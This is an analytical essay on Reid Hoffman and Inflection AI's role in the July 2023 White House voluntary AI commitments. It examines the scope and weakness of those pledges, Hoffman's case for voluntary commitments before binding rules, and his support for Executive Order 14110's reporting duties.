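# Reid Hoffman, Inflection AI and the July 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments

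## What the seven companies pledged, and Inflection's part in it

On 21 July 2023, seven American technology companies made eight non-binding pledges to the White House about the safety of their artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House called the pledges voluntary commitments and attached no penalty for breaking them. In October 2023, President Biden built on them in Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

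Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, also co-founded Inflection, the youngest of the seven companies. He praised the voluntary approach and then backed the executive order, and people commonly describe him as preferring voluntary commitments to legislation. Whether that description fits depends partly on what the companies promised, which was narrower and more openly temporary than the announcement suggested.

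### Hoffman and Inflection in mid-2023

Hoffman, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan founded Inflection in early 2022. Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, became chief executive, and Simonyan became chief scientist. In the founding announcement, published by the venture capital firm Greylock, Suleyman said that Greylock would incubate the company and that Hoffman would remain a full-time partner at the firm. Inflection released its first product, a chatbot named Pi, in May 2023. The company intended Pi more as a companion for talking through decisions and difficult conversations than as a tool for looking things up.

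The founders set Inflection up as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh the interests of society alongside those of stockholders. In Greylock's podcast interview *The AI Friend Zone* that month, Hoffman said the structure lets directors base decisions on a mission, whereas an ordinary company's directors answer basically to shareholders. Suleyman called the structure experimental and acknowledged that it would not solve every problem.

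On 29 June 2023, three weeks before the White House event, Inflection AI (2023) announced a $1.3 billion funding round led by Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the chipmaker Nvidia. The round brought its total funding to $1.525 billion. BNN Bloomberg's *Inflection AI raises $1.3 billion from Reid Hoffman, Bill Gates and Nvidia* cited an unnamed source who said the round valued the company at $4 billion. Inflection and its partners were building a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train larger models.

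Hoffman had ties to two more of the seven signatories. Microsoft's *2023 Proxy Statement* (2023) lists him as a director since 2017 and a member of the board committee that oversees responsible AI and reviews the company's public policy agenda. He had also invested in and advised OpenAI from its founding in 2015 and left its board in March 2023, citing possible conflicts of interest (Malay Mail, 2023). According to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had insisted that he leave. By the same account, Hoffman played down his role at Inflection and told people that its main purpose was to help Suleyman.

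*AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* (Meyer, 2023) quoted two corporate governance specialists, Nell Minow and Charles Elson, who thought a director in Hoffman's position should give up one of the competing roles. Meyer explained that the arrangement was legal because the American ban on shared directors does not apply to startups such as Inflection. Semafor's reporter took a milder view, arguing that Hoffman had little reason to misuse what he knew because Inflection's failure would have made no material difference to his wealth or reputation. Hoffman still had close ties to companies that made the voluntary commitments he praised, which is a reason to read his arguments with some care but not to assume they are wrong.

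Suleyman represented Inflection in Washington. The official record on GovInfo, the US government's publications site, lists him among the seven company representatives in the Roosevelt Room, along with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The attendance list in the press pool reports preserved by the American Presidency Project (2023) matches, and Hoffman appears on neither. In May, the administration had convened the chief executives of only four companies, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Experts at the think tank CNAS (2023) judged that, with Amazon, Meta and Inflection added, the group included most of the developers with the skill and computing power to build a frontier model, meaning one at least as capable as the best models of the day.

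### The eight commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the full text of the commitments, is about three pages long and groups the pledges under safety, security and trust. Some pledges are much more precise than others.

**Safety.** The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. Testers were to examine whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to obtain, whether it helps people find or exploit software flaws, what it can do with other tools or physical equipment, whether it can copy itself, and whether it discriminates. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a commentary by the law firm WilmerHale, observed that the companies had not agreed on common tests or benchmarks. They also named no result that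 would oblige them to hold a model back, so a company could find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway without breaking the letter of this pledge.

The companies also promised to share information about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Each would set up or join a forum for developing common safety standards. The text's example of such a standard is the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has joined a forum, but it is harder to know whether the members share anything useful there. The wording is also permissive: the forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about emerging risks.

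**Security.** Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. The companies pledged to guard unreleased weights as they would their most valuable trade secrets. They would limit access to staff who need it for their jobs, run a program to detect insider threats and store the weights in a suitably secure environment. These steps are specific, but outsiders have little way to confirm them. The pledge leaves companies free to publish their weights.

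The companies also agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding AI systems to their existing bug bounty programs. This is probably the easiest of the eight commitments to verify, since it only requires checking whether such a program exists. The text sets no minimum for the program's size or rewards.

**Trust.** The companies promised ways for people to tell whether sound or images came from an AI system, through watermarks or data recording their origin, and tools for checking whether a particular item came from a company's own system. The pledge does not cover text. It applies only to systems introduced after a company has developed its watermark, and it sets no deadline for developing one. It also exempts content that people would readily recognize as artificial, such as the default voices of AI assistants. Pi produced text and spoken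 conversation, so this pledge would have required little of Inflection.

The companies also pledged to publish a report on each significant new model release, covering the model's capabilities, its limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of safety evaluations and adversarial tests. They could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that they judged irresponsible to disclose. WilmerHale noted that the text does not specify how detailed the reports must be.

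The last two pledges are the loosest. In one, the companies promised to prioritize research on societal risks, and committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children. In the other, they agreed to support AI work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and to back education about the technology. It is hard to see how a company could break either one, and the pledge on climate and cancer restrains nobody, since AI companies already had commercial reasons to do that work.

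When Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to measure compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), they found that the text gives no clear criteria for deciding whether a company has done enough, so they had to turn the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own. The pledges also did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, as O'Brien and Miller reported on the day of the announcement in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023).

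### Which models the commitments covered

A short clause before the list of commitments affects their force more than most of the wording in the list. Under this clause, pledges that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause gives examples of that frontier: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Every product the seven companies had on the market that day was therefore exempt from those pledges.

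The announcement gave the public little sign that the commitments were limited to frontier models. In the White House fact sheet, archived in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies agree to test "their AI systems before their release", with no mention of a frontier. Biden also left out the limit when he called the commitments "real" and "concrete" in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

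The clause also includes no benchmark or amount of computing power for deciding when one model is "overall more powerful" than another. "Current" could mean as of July 2023, or it could move forward with each new release. With a fixed date, the pledges would cover more and more models as the technology improves, but with a moving one, a company that always trails the leader would never come under the model-specific pledges.

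That last possibility mattered for Inflection. A month before the White House event the company had published a technical memo, Inflection AI's *Inflection-1* (2023), on the model that powered Pi. Inflection claimed that the model was the best of those trained with a similar amount of computing, and ranked it "behind only PaLM-2 (L) and GPT-4 overall". The memo's own figures, in percent, show how far behind:

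| Test | Inflection-1 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 (large) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 72.7 | 70.0 | 78.3 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 62.9 | 57.1 | 80.7 | 92.0 |
| HumanEval (writing computer code) | 35.4 | 48.1 | not given | 67.0 |

GPT-4's training had included part of the GSM8K training set, as Inflection pointed out, and this may have inflated GPT-4's mathematics score. Inflection also tested the underlying model rather than Pi, whose further training strengthened some abilities and suppressed others. But the gap on MMLU is nearly 14 points, and Inflection did not claim to have matched GPT-4, so the product Inflection was offering the public in July 2023 fell outside the clause.

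So the pledges on red-teaming, weight security, bounties, watermarking and public reporting, which apply only to models "in scope" or "within scope", did not yet require Inflection to do anything about Pi. The pledges on information sharing, societal research and society's great challenges, which are among the vaguest, have no such limit and applied to the company at once.

A bigger model might have crossed the July threshold. In the blog post that accompanied the memo, Inflection AI's *Inflection-1* (2023), the company promised details of a model in the same computing class as GPT-4. When it finished training its next model that November, Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) described it as the "second most capable LLM" (large language model) "in the world". The model still ahead was probably GPT-4, in which case Inflection-2 did not cross the threshold either.

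On 12 September 2023 eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The version they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. Most of the new signatories were far from the frontier, so the July clause might never have applied to them. The September clause would cover a company's next real improvement on its own best model, even if the company lagged far behind OpenAI. Inflection-2, which Inflection described as substantially more capable than its predecessor, would have qualified, but the September text contains no provision extending the new clause to the original seven companies.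 It also softens the red-teaming pledge, whose list of dangers now applies only "where relevant" to a model's capabilities and use. Apple signed in July 2024, as Wang and colleagues record, which brought the number of companies to sixteen.

### How long the commitments were to last

The companies also stated that they intended the commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Stating an intention is weaker than making a promise, and the text has no procedure for a company that changes its mind. In its introduction to the July text, the White House called the pledges "only a first step" toward binding obligations and added that managing the risks would require new laws and enforcement. According to WilmerHale, Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, said that the administration would ask Congress for authority to make the companies'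 actions permanent. In September the White House described the commitments as a bridge to government action.

A company could therefore sign in July 2023 without opposing legislation. If anything, the text was written on the assumption that regulation would come.

### Inflection's own statement

Inflection said it was already applying some of the pledges to its existing product, which the scope clause did not require. Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* (2023), published the same day, singled out three pledges: red-teaming, public honesty about limitations, and sharing information with other companies and governments. The company wrote that it was already acting on the first two. It said that its safety team continuously tested its models and worked with outside experts, and that it kept a public list of Pi's known limitations, with a paper on safety to follow. It did not limit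 these practices to models above a frontier threshold. Later assessments examined whether the company kept its pledges.

Inflection also wanted AI kept out of electioneering. With the 2024 American election in view, its statement called for a law to "ban the use of AIs and chatbots around the ballot box". The company described the voluntary measures as the right next step and hoped they would eventually lead to "comprehensive regulation". Microsoft, on whose board Hoffman sat, took a similar position that day. O'Brien and Miller reported that its president, Brad Smith, backed a licensing regime for highly capable models.

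No individual signed Inflection's statement. Hoffman was on the company's board, but Suleyman ran the company, so the call for an election law is better evidence of what Inflection wanted in July 2023 than of what Hoffman wanted.

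## Hoffman's case for voluntary commitments before binding rules

Hoffman made his case for starting with voluntary commitments mostly in interviews, a piece at a time. At its strongest, it goes as follows:

1. A government that asks companies what they will commit to learns which safety measures are feasible. Outsiders can then point out what is missing, and officials can turn the result into guidance.
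2. The people who build AI systems understand them best, so they should help to shape the rules.
3. Nobody can foresee most of the harms of a new technology. Companies should release it, and regulators should respond to the problems that appear.
4. Delay also does harm, because people go without the benefits in the meantime.

This argument is about what should come first, so someone could accept all four claims and still want a statute within a year or two.

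### Finding out what is feasible

Hoffman described the process most fully in a late 2023 podcast interview, Masters of Scale's *Inside Reid Hoffman’s meeting with President Biden*. By his account, the White House began by pressing companies for commitments that were more than slogans. The offers showed officials which risks the companies recognized and what the companies thought they could do about them. Officials then asked university researchers and others what was missing, hired specialists and coordinated the federal agencies. The results included what Hoffman called "amplifications of the voluntary commitments for an industry guideline". He thought the process was a "masterclass" in dealing with something that neither industry nor government fully understood.

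Inflection's experience with bug bounties gives Hoffman's case some support. The company started a small, closed bounty program after signing the July pledges. By October, its *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) reported that companies' programs differed on what counts as a vulnerability in an AI model and how to rate its severity. Legislators who made bounties compulsory in July would have had to define "vulnerability" without knowing about these differences.

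But an offer shows only what a company is willing to do, which may be much less than it could do. The July pledges did not require companies to withhold models that failed safety evaluations, yet three months later Inflection wrote that it would not launch a model that failed its internal ones. So at least one signatory thought such a promise was feasible, and the government's request for commitments had not produced it.

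Under Hoffman's process, outsiders could have pointed out the gap, but their advice matters only if the government can require companies to follow it. Otherwise, companies can reject any guidance that would be expensive to follow.

### Expertise and self-interest

In a January 2025 Council on Foreign Relations talk, *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?*, Hoffman defended the role of industry. He said companies would inevitably develop most AI, and he argued against governments shutting those companies' people out of the discussion because "nobody else actually really understands it". He said academics are very smart but generally do not understand what happens at scale.

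Few people want to exclude AI developers completely. The harder question is who should make the final decisions, since a person can know how a model works without knowing how much risk the public should accept. Hoffman's claim also fits poorly with his own account of the White House process, because outsiders who do not understand the technology would be badly placed to tell officials what the companies have left out.

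Another danger is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its regulators. Hoffman's stakes in several AI companies make this a fair question to ask him. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he recalled critics who thought he talked about a race with China because he wanted the freedom to invest. He replied that he was speaking for society as well as for his industry. A year later, in Masters of Scale's *AI’s new tune, Davos & the need for CEO courage*, he said he would trade away his own economic interest "in a heartbeat" for society's sake. He may well mean it, but he could still be wrong in ways that benefit his investments.

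Hoffman had a better answer in his January 2025 talk, where he proposed audits modeled on those in corporate finance. Developers would say what they were testing for, auditors would check, and the government could inspect the results even if the public could not. He also sketched penalties, using the example of social media videos of terrorist attacks. A platform would pay little if one person saw such a video, but the charge would rise at 10,000 viewers and again at 100,000. The platform would work out for itself how to avoid the charges.

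This is a sensible division of labor, since the government sets the goal and the company uses its expertise to find the method. The auditors, whom Hoffman called the companies' "own", are a weak point because they would presumably depend on those companies for their fees. The proposal is also for binding regulation, because no government can collect rising penalties under a voluntary pledge.

### Cars and seat belts

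Hoffman prefers iterative deployment, which means releasing a technology, watching what goes wrong and correcting it, with rules made in response to observed harms. He defended it in *Superagency*, which he co-wrote and published in January 2025, and his usual example is the car. "You get on the road and then solve it as you go," he said in Inc.'s *Here’s How LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman Says AI Needs to Be Regulated* (2025). In the same interview he called seat belts a good thing and an example of how regulation can help both society and technology.

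The comparison supports Hoffman's point about timing, since legislators who tried to write a complete safety code before anyone had driven a car would probably have got much of it wrong. It is a weaker argument for voluntary commitments, because seat belts became universal through legal mandates. Hoffman conceded this when he told the story at the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that industry "pushed back" and that the public side rightly insisted. The manufacturers presumably understood cars best, but they resisted a measure that worked, and legislators overruled them.

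The example also does not show how long to wait before making a rule. People died in cars before seat belts were compulsory, and Hoffman does not say how much harm should trigger a rule.

That autumn, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took a different view of when to regulate. Inc. quoted him as writing that "there will surely be some crisis" and that a transparency regime should already exist when it comes. Hoffman told the magazine that regulation should respond to "what we can actually see". But regulators can see much of what happens inside an AI company only if the company is required to show them, so Hoffman's approach seems to need something like Clark's regime. Hoffman came close to accepting this in January 2025, when he said that early regulation should identify the harms to prevent and find ways to measure them.

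He applied the same reasoning to medicine in January 2026. Asked by Masters of Scale whether AI was any closer to having its seat belts, he answered "Not really" and then proposed a legal safe harbor for companies that offer AI medical assistants, provided the assistant reminds users that it is not a doctor and that they should see one if they can. He said regulators should eventually decide how many errors are acceptable, but that they could begin to understand this only after deployment.

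That goes too far. Researchers can measure many of a medical assistant's errors beforehand by testing it on past cases or in supervised trials, although wider use will turn up others. A safe harbor is also a legal rule written before the evidence is in. Hoffman seems more comfortable with early rules that permit something than with ones that forbid it.

### Harms that nobody can reverse

People can learn from a mistake only if they can recover from it, so regulators need to write rules about biological weapons before the first engineered epidemic.

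When the presider at the Council on Foreign Relations asked Hoffman how he would regulate AI, he began with rogue states, terrorists and criminals who might take down the electricity grid. He argued that governments should guard against those dangers first because the damage would be extreme, and should monitor and discuss most of the rest.

He also wanted caution about publishing model weights, although he had spent eleven years on the board of Mozilla, which makes open-source software. Anyone can inspect ordinary open-source code and make it safer. With published weights, he argued, people can use the model but can do little to analyze it, and someone could alter it to give advice on making anthrax. He probably understates what researchers learn from open models, but a company cannot take its weights back once strangers have copied them, so trial and error is a poor approach to releasing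 them. The July 2023 pledges did not restrict such releases.

Hoffman had already raised these exceptions in Conversations with Tyler's *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI* (2023), recorded two months before the White House pledges. He told the economist Tyler Cowen that open source was "less safe" and urged care with autonomous systems and self-improving code. If someone had released a self-evolving bot, he said, "We should go capture it or kill it today."

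Hoffman's reply is a good one, but it concedes part of his position. Officials who guard against an AI-assisted anthrax attack before one happens are acting on an imagined harm, which he elsewhere tells regulators not to do. The question is then which imagined harms deserve protection in advance. Hoffman's test is "really bad harm at scale", but people who accept that test can still disagree about how likely a given disaster is.

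### The cost of delay

Hoffman's fourth claim is that caution also harms people. Sternlicht (2023), in *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to ‘fumble the future’*, reported Hoffman's view that society would have no cars today, and would be worse off, if people had considered only the crashes and injuries. In January 2025 Hoffman gave the more concrete example of a medical assistant on every smartphone, better than the average family doctor and costing less than $5 an hour to run. He held the people who could build it responsible for the suffering that occurs before it arrives.

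Hoffman also thought delay could make AI less safe, because later systems would bring better tools for safety. He said on *Conversations with Tyler* that he had made this argument to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan, and had warned them that the "slow down" narrative was itself dangerous. That September, he called a halt "foolish" and "anti-humanist" (quoted in Prakash, 2023, *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development*).

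This argument applies much more to a general pause than to a law. A law that made companies report their test results or protect their model weights would take some time and money to comply with, but it would not have to delay the release of an AI medical assistant for long. The voluntary commitments also asked companies to test models before release, which takes time.

Hoffman explained his opposition to a pause most clearly in *The Future of Work Is Here* (2026), an interview with California's governor, Gavin Newsom. He said he was "vehemently opposed" to the idea because, if someone called for a pause, the developers who care about humanity would stop, while those who don't would carry on and build the AI.

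This is a strong objection to a voluntary pause. It also applies to voluntary safety commitments, for much the same reason, because careful companies accept the burdens while careless ones decline to sign. Sixteen companies made the White House pledges, but Elon Musk's xAI, which Hoffman has criticized more harshly than any other AI developer, did not. A statute would bind every company in its jurisdiction. It would not bind developers in China, which also worries Hoffman, but the pledges do not bind them either.

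### Whether he wanted pledges instead of law

Hoffman supported binding rules in general terms before, during and after the White House process. In May 2023 he said on Conversations with Tyler that developers should be legally responsible when a model fails within an agreed set of safety tests, and users for what happens outside those tests. He favored the Commerce Department as the main regulator. He also expected an early rule requiring some person to be accountable for every AI system.

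In October 2023, shortly before the executive order, Hoffman and Suleyman appeared together at an event in New York. According to Axios' *Inflection AI founders on Trump, Twitter and Pi*, both urged the government to regulate powerful AI, despite the risk that regulation would not work. In October 2025, Hoffman told Inc. that regulation can have a positive impact if governments do it "smart in the right way".

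The evidence suggests that Hoffman wanted voluntary commitments first and binding rules later. But "regulation" covers agency rules and executive orders as well as statutes, and he seldom specified what a legislature should pass.

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Hoffman criticized the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. He recalled thinking, as the Europeans were passing it, that they were in effect telling the AI industry not to build there, which he called "terrible for you, and terrible for the world". He also compared Europe to a referee in a football match between America and China, and said that the referee never wins.

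Examples of Hoffman opposing a particular American AI law are harder to find. I could not easily find a statement from him on SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, though silence would not show that he supported it.

It is also unclear whether Hoffman endorses SB 53, the transparency law that California passed in 2025. The summary published with *The Future of Work Is Here* describes him as favoring data-driven policy like SB 53. In the conversation, he agreed with Newsom that transparency is "the beginning". But when Newsom brought up the law and asked for his perspective, Hoffman talked about the character of the people who run AI companies.

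Hoffman's objection to the GDPR is consistent with his other statements. He dislikes detailed prohibitions that legislators write before they have evidence, and in January 2025 he mocked rules made up of "thou shalt not and thou shalt only". Most of this criticism would not apply to a statute based on measurement, audits and penalties.

### Suleyman and Inflection's safety policy

Suleyman wanted more than the pledges. At the October 2023 event, he predicted that AI would be 100 times more powerful within several years. Axios reported that he believed keeping AI under human control would require coordinated containment within ten years. Both men opposed a pause, but Hoffman was more optimistic and thought AI needed room to develop so that the tools for long-term control could emerge.

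Inflection published its frontier safety policy on 30 October 2023, the day of the executive order, and it reads much more like Suleyman than Hoffman. Inflection wrote that the industry must give up "launch and iterate" and learn to "iterate and launch", which meant testing a model many times before the public could use it. Its safety team would be independent of the product teams and could delay a launch or scrap a feature. Outside experts would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The company also supported regulations and treaties and called for an international AI safety panel modeled on the one for climate change.

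Hoffman's advice to get on the road and solve problems along the way is hard to reconcile with Inflection's testing before launch. The two positions overlap, since Inflection also promised to monitor its models after launch, and Hoffman wanted the gravest dangers dealt with in advance. But Inflection's tests went well beyond catastrophic risks to cover hateful conduct, explicit content and the way Pi handled people in distress. A company following Hoffman's approach might leave such problems until users ran into them.

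The policy shows that a young company with a commercial product thought it could do much of this work before release, though it does not show that Hoffman agreed with every line. Inflection still set its own standards, and no outsider could enforce them.

### From the dispute with Sacks to late 2026

In October 2025 Hoffman defended Anthropic against the charge that it wanted too much regulation. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Critics of voluntary commitments usually fear that companies will keep the rules weak, but Sacks thought a large company was seeking strict rules that smaller rivals could not afford.

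*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes the exchange that followed. Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that Greylock had invested in it. He also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and complained that some other labs "clearly disregard safety and societal impact". Sacks called him a leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Hoffman replied that he was available whenever Sacks wanted a professional conversation.

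Neither man's reply did much to settle the question of regulatory capture. Hoffman defended how Anthropic and the others deployed their products, but he did not endorse Anthropic's support for SB 53 or its opposition to a federal ban on state AI laws. The episode is therefore better evidence of his trust in certain companies than of any view about legislation.

His remarks in 2026 moved further toward government intervention. In January he told Masters of Scale that children might need more protection, partly because of "bad actors like xAI", whose chatbot Grok he accused of producing sexualized images of children. This was consistent with his approach of responding to harms once they appear, but by his account, relying on a company's goodwill had already failed in this case.

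In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable and Mythos, over security concerns. Hoffman, who had invested in the company, considered this mostly bad news. In Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*, he complained that officials had shown no principle, predictability or "rule of law", and had not explained why they singled out Anthropic. He accepted that the government should intervene against major cyber and biological threats when necessary. He did not call for a statute, though one of the main things a statute can provide is general rules that officials must apply to every company.

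By September he was taking the largest risks more seriously, at least in public. In January 2025 he had described debates about superintelligence as science fiction conversations. In *AI for All Americans*, Hoffman (2026) wrote, "There is genuine existential risk". He applauded a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow advances in the most powerful models, place independent evaluators inside the companies and coordinate government safety requirements. He still rejected a complete moratorium because he thought it would hand power to less accountable developers. He also thought Amodei's plan left out how ordinary Americans would benefit, and he wanted companies and governments to negotiate that as well.

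Hoffman still does not advocate slowing down in general. At a conference in December, he said, "It's not by slowing down we get better predictive abilities" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Reid Hoffman predicts a ‘cyber hurricane’ next year*). He expected a wave of cyberattacks in 2027 and wanted more computing power to go into defense. He pointed to attacks that October on supermarket refrigerators in France as an early sign. He thought the attackers were probably Iranian and had probably used open-weight models stripped of their safety limits, though he said he had no inside information. France has blamed a unit tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denies it.

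One can reject a pause and still support Amodei's slower pace, but Hoffman's older claim that speed brings safety now looks weaker on his own evidence. In July, Hoffman introduced a post titled *Asymmetric Cyber Warfare is Here* by warning that "AI helps attackers first and defenders second." If that is right, faster progress brings the danger before the remedy, unless someone makes sure defenders get the new tools early.

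## What Hoffman supported and opposed in Executive Order 14110

Most of Hoffman's remarks about regulation are general, but he also commented specifically on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. He approved of nearly all of it, including a requirement that companies report to the government.

The order is nearly 20,000 words long. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, counted 136 deliverables, including 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations. Most were tasks for federal agencies, and only a few paragraphs put duties directly on AI developers.

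### The duty to report

Those paragraphs are in section 4.2 of the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown that they intended to. The term means a large, broadly capable model that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Such a model met the definition even if the company added safeguards for users.

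Companies would have to tell the government:

- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attack;
- who held the model weights, and how they guarded them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done about the results.

Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that presidents typically use to make manufacturers fill government orders first.

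The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. Until then, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. This list closely follows the July red-teaming pledge but leaves out discrimination.

During that first period, a company that had run no tests would have had no results to report. Twenty state attorneys general, whose letter Chilson quotes, thought the order also required companies to conduct tests. The text is less clear about what would happen after NIST published its guidelines. But section 4.2 did not let the government block a model that did badly in tests.

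The July commitments had referred only to the industry frontier, but the order set numerical thresholds, which would apply until the Commerce Department chose its own. Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners also had to report any computing cluster in a single data center that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

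### Which pledges became duties

| July 2023 pledge | What the order required of AI developers |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Report the results to the government |
| Sharing information about risks | Report to the government; sharing with other companies stayed voluntary |
| Guarding model weights | Report who holds the weights and how they protect them |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | Nothing |
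| Marking AI-generated sound and images | Nothing; the Commerce Department would study the methods and write guidance |
| Public reports on new models | Nothing; the compulsory reports went to the government |
| Research on societal risks | Nothing; agencies received their own tasks on discrimination and privacy |
| Work on society's great challenges | Nothing; agencies would support such work |

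The order made parts of three pledges compulsory, in each case by requiring developers to report to the government, though the public would not necessarily learn what they reported. The order set no minimum standard, so a developer could report weak security and still comply.

Biden's order asked only for a public consultation and a report on published model weights, which Hoffman considered dangerous. It was firmer with companies outside AI development. It required agencies that fund biological research to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a screening framework. It also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. Hoffman sat on the board of Microsoft, one of the largest of those cloud companies.

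### A worked example: Inflection-2

Three weeks after the order, Inflection AI announced that it had trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, using about 10²⁵ operations. This was about a tenth of the order's general reporting threshold of 10²⁶, so Inflection did not have to report the model to the government, even though the company ranked it second in the world.

Inflection's planned cluster of 22,000 chips also fell short of the threshold for clusters. insideHPC's *22,000 GPUs* (2023) gave its speed as 22 exaFLOPS, or 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a little over a fifth of the threshold. The chips run about twice as fast at the lower precision that Inflection used for Inflection-2, but even then the cluster would have been below half the threshold.

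Inflection's next model might have reached the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At its theoretical maximum of 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, the company's full cluster would need about 53 days to perform that many. Real training runs are well below the maximum speed, so four months is more realistic. The Decoder reported that Inflection planned a model about ten times larger within about six months. If that meant ten times the computing, the model would have almost exactly met the threshold. Inflection was also inviting engineers to join it "as we scale 100x from here", an increase that would have taken it far past the threshold.

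Because the order covered planned training as well as finished models, Inflection might have had to report before training began. It never reached that point, because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. But when Hoffman endorsed the reporting duty, there was a real chance it would apply to his own company.

Inflection AI also welcomed the order, in one sentence of its statement *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*. Next to that sentence was a reminder that the company had signed the July commitments. Most of the statement praised the G7 code, another set of voluntary principles, and none of it objected to any part of the order.

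### Hoffman's verdicts

Hoffman gave his most precise judgment of the order on 15 November 2023, at an AI conference shortly after he met Biden. Newcomer's *Two Titans on the Future of AI* reported that he called himself "a 95%-98% supporter" of it. He endorsed reporting and monitoring, red-team testing, and voluntary commitments that the government might eventually enforce through the Defense Production Act. He objected to having the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) watch the AI industry for anti-competitive conduct.

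On 12 December he called the order a "very good start" and "exactly the kind of approach we should be taking", as Sternlicht reported. On 30 January 2025, ten days after President Trump revoked it, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that it had been "very well developed and handled". He said he liked the security plans, red-teaming and the monitoring of AI "at a very high scale".

The reporting duty was mandatory. The word "eventually" in Newcomer's summary makes it sound more distant than it was, since the Commerce Department had 90 days to impose it. That word is Newcomer's and may not reflect how Hoffman understood the order. Hoffman expressed approval of the order three times over 14 months without objecting to being compelled. Someone who opposed binding rules on principle would have included the reporting duty in the few percent he rejected.

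His approval is limited evidence, because the duty was light. Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley* (2023) noted that almost all the speakers at the November conference endorsed the order, partly because it was cautious about mandates. Even the investor Vinod Khosla, who dismissed talk of existential risk as "nonsensical", called the order "okay". Hoffman did go further than some of his peers. When asked about the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto against government oversight, he said it was "kind of dumb" to think that major technologies had no negative side effects.

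### The exception for competition policy

Biden told federal agencies to promote competition in AI, including by stopping unlawful collusion and preventing dominant firms from disadvantaging rivals. Because the FTC, which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, is formally independent of the president, Biden only "encouraged" it to consider using its existing powers, including its power to make rules. Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, thought this distinction mattered little in practice because presidents nominate the commissioners.

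Hoffman said at the November conference, "Startups are not being impeded right now." He acknowledged that he had been the "first money in" at OpenAI, through his foundation, but did not think his companies' position constrained competition "on any level".

The objection fits his general view that rules should follow observed harms, and Inflection's quick rise was some evidence for it. But the company had relied on money from Microsoft and Nvidia, and on Nvidia's chips. The order warned that dominant firms could use their control of chips, computing power, cloud storage and data against competitors, and Inflection depended on large companies for at least two of these.

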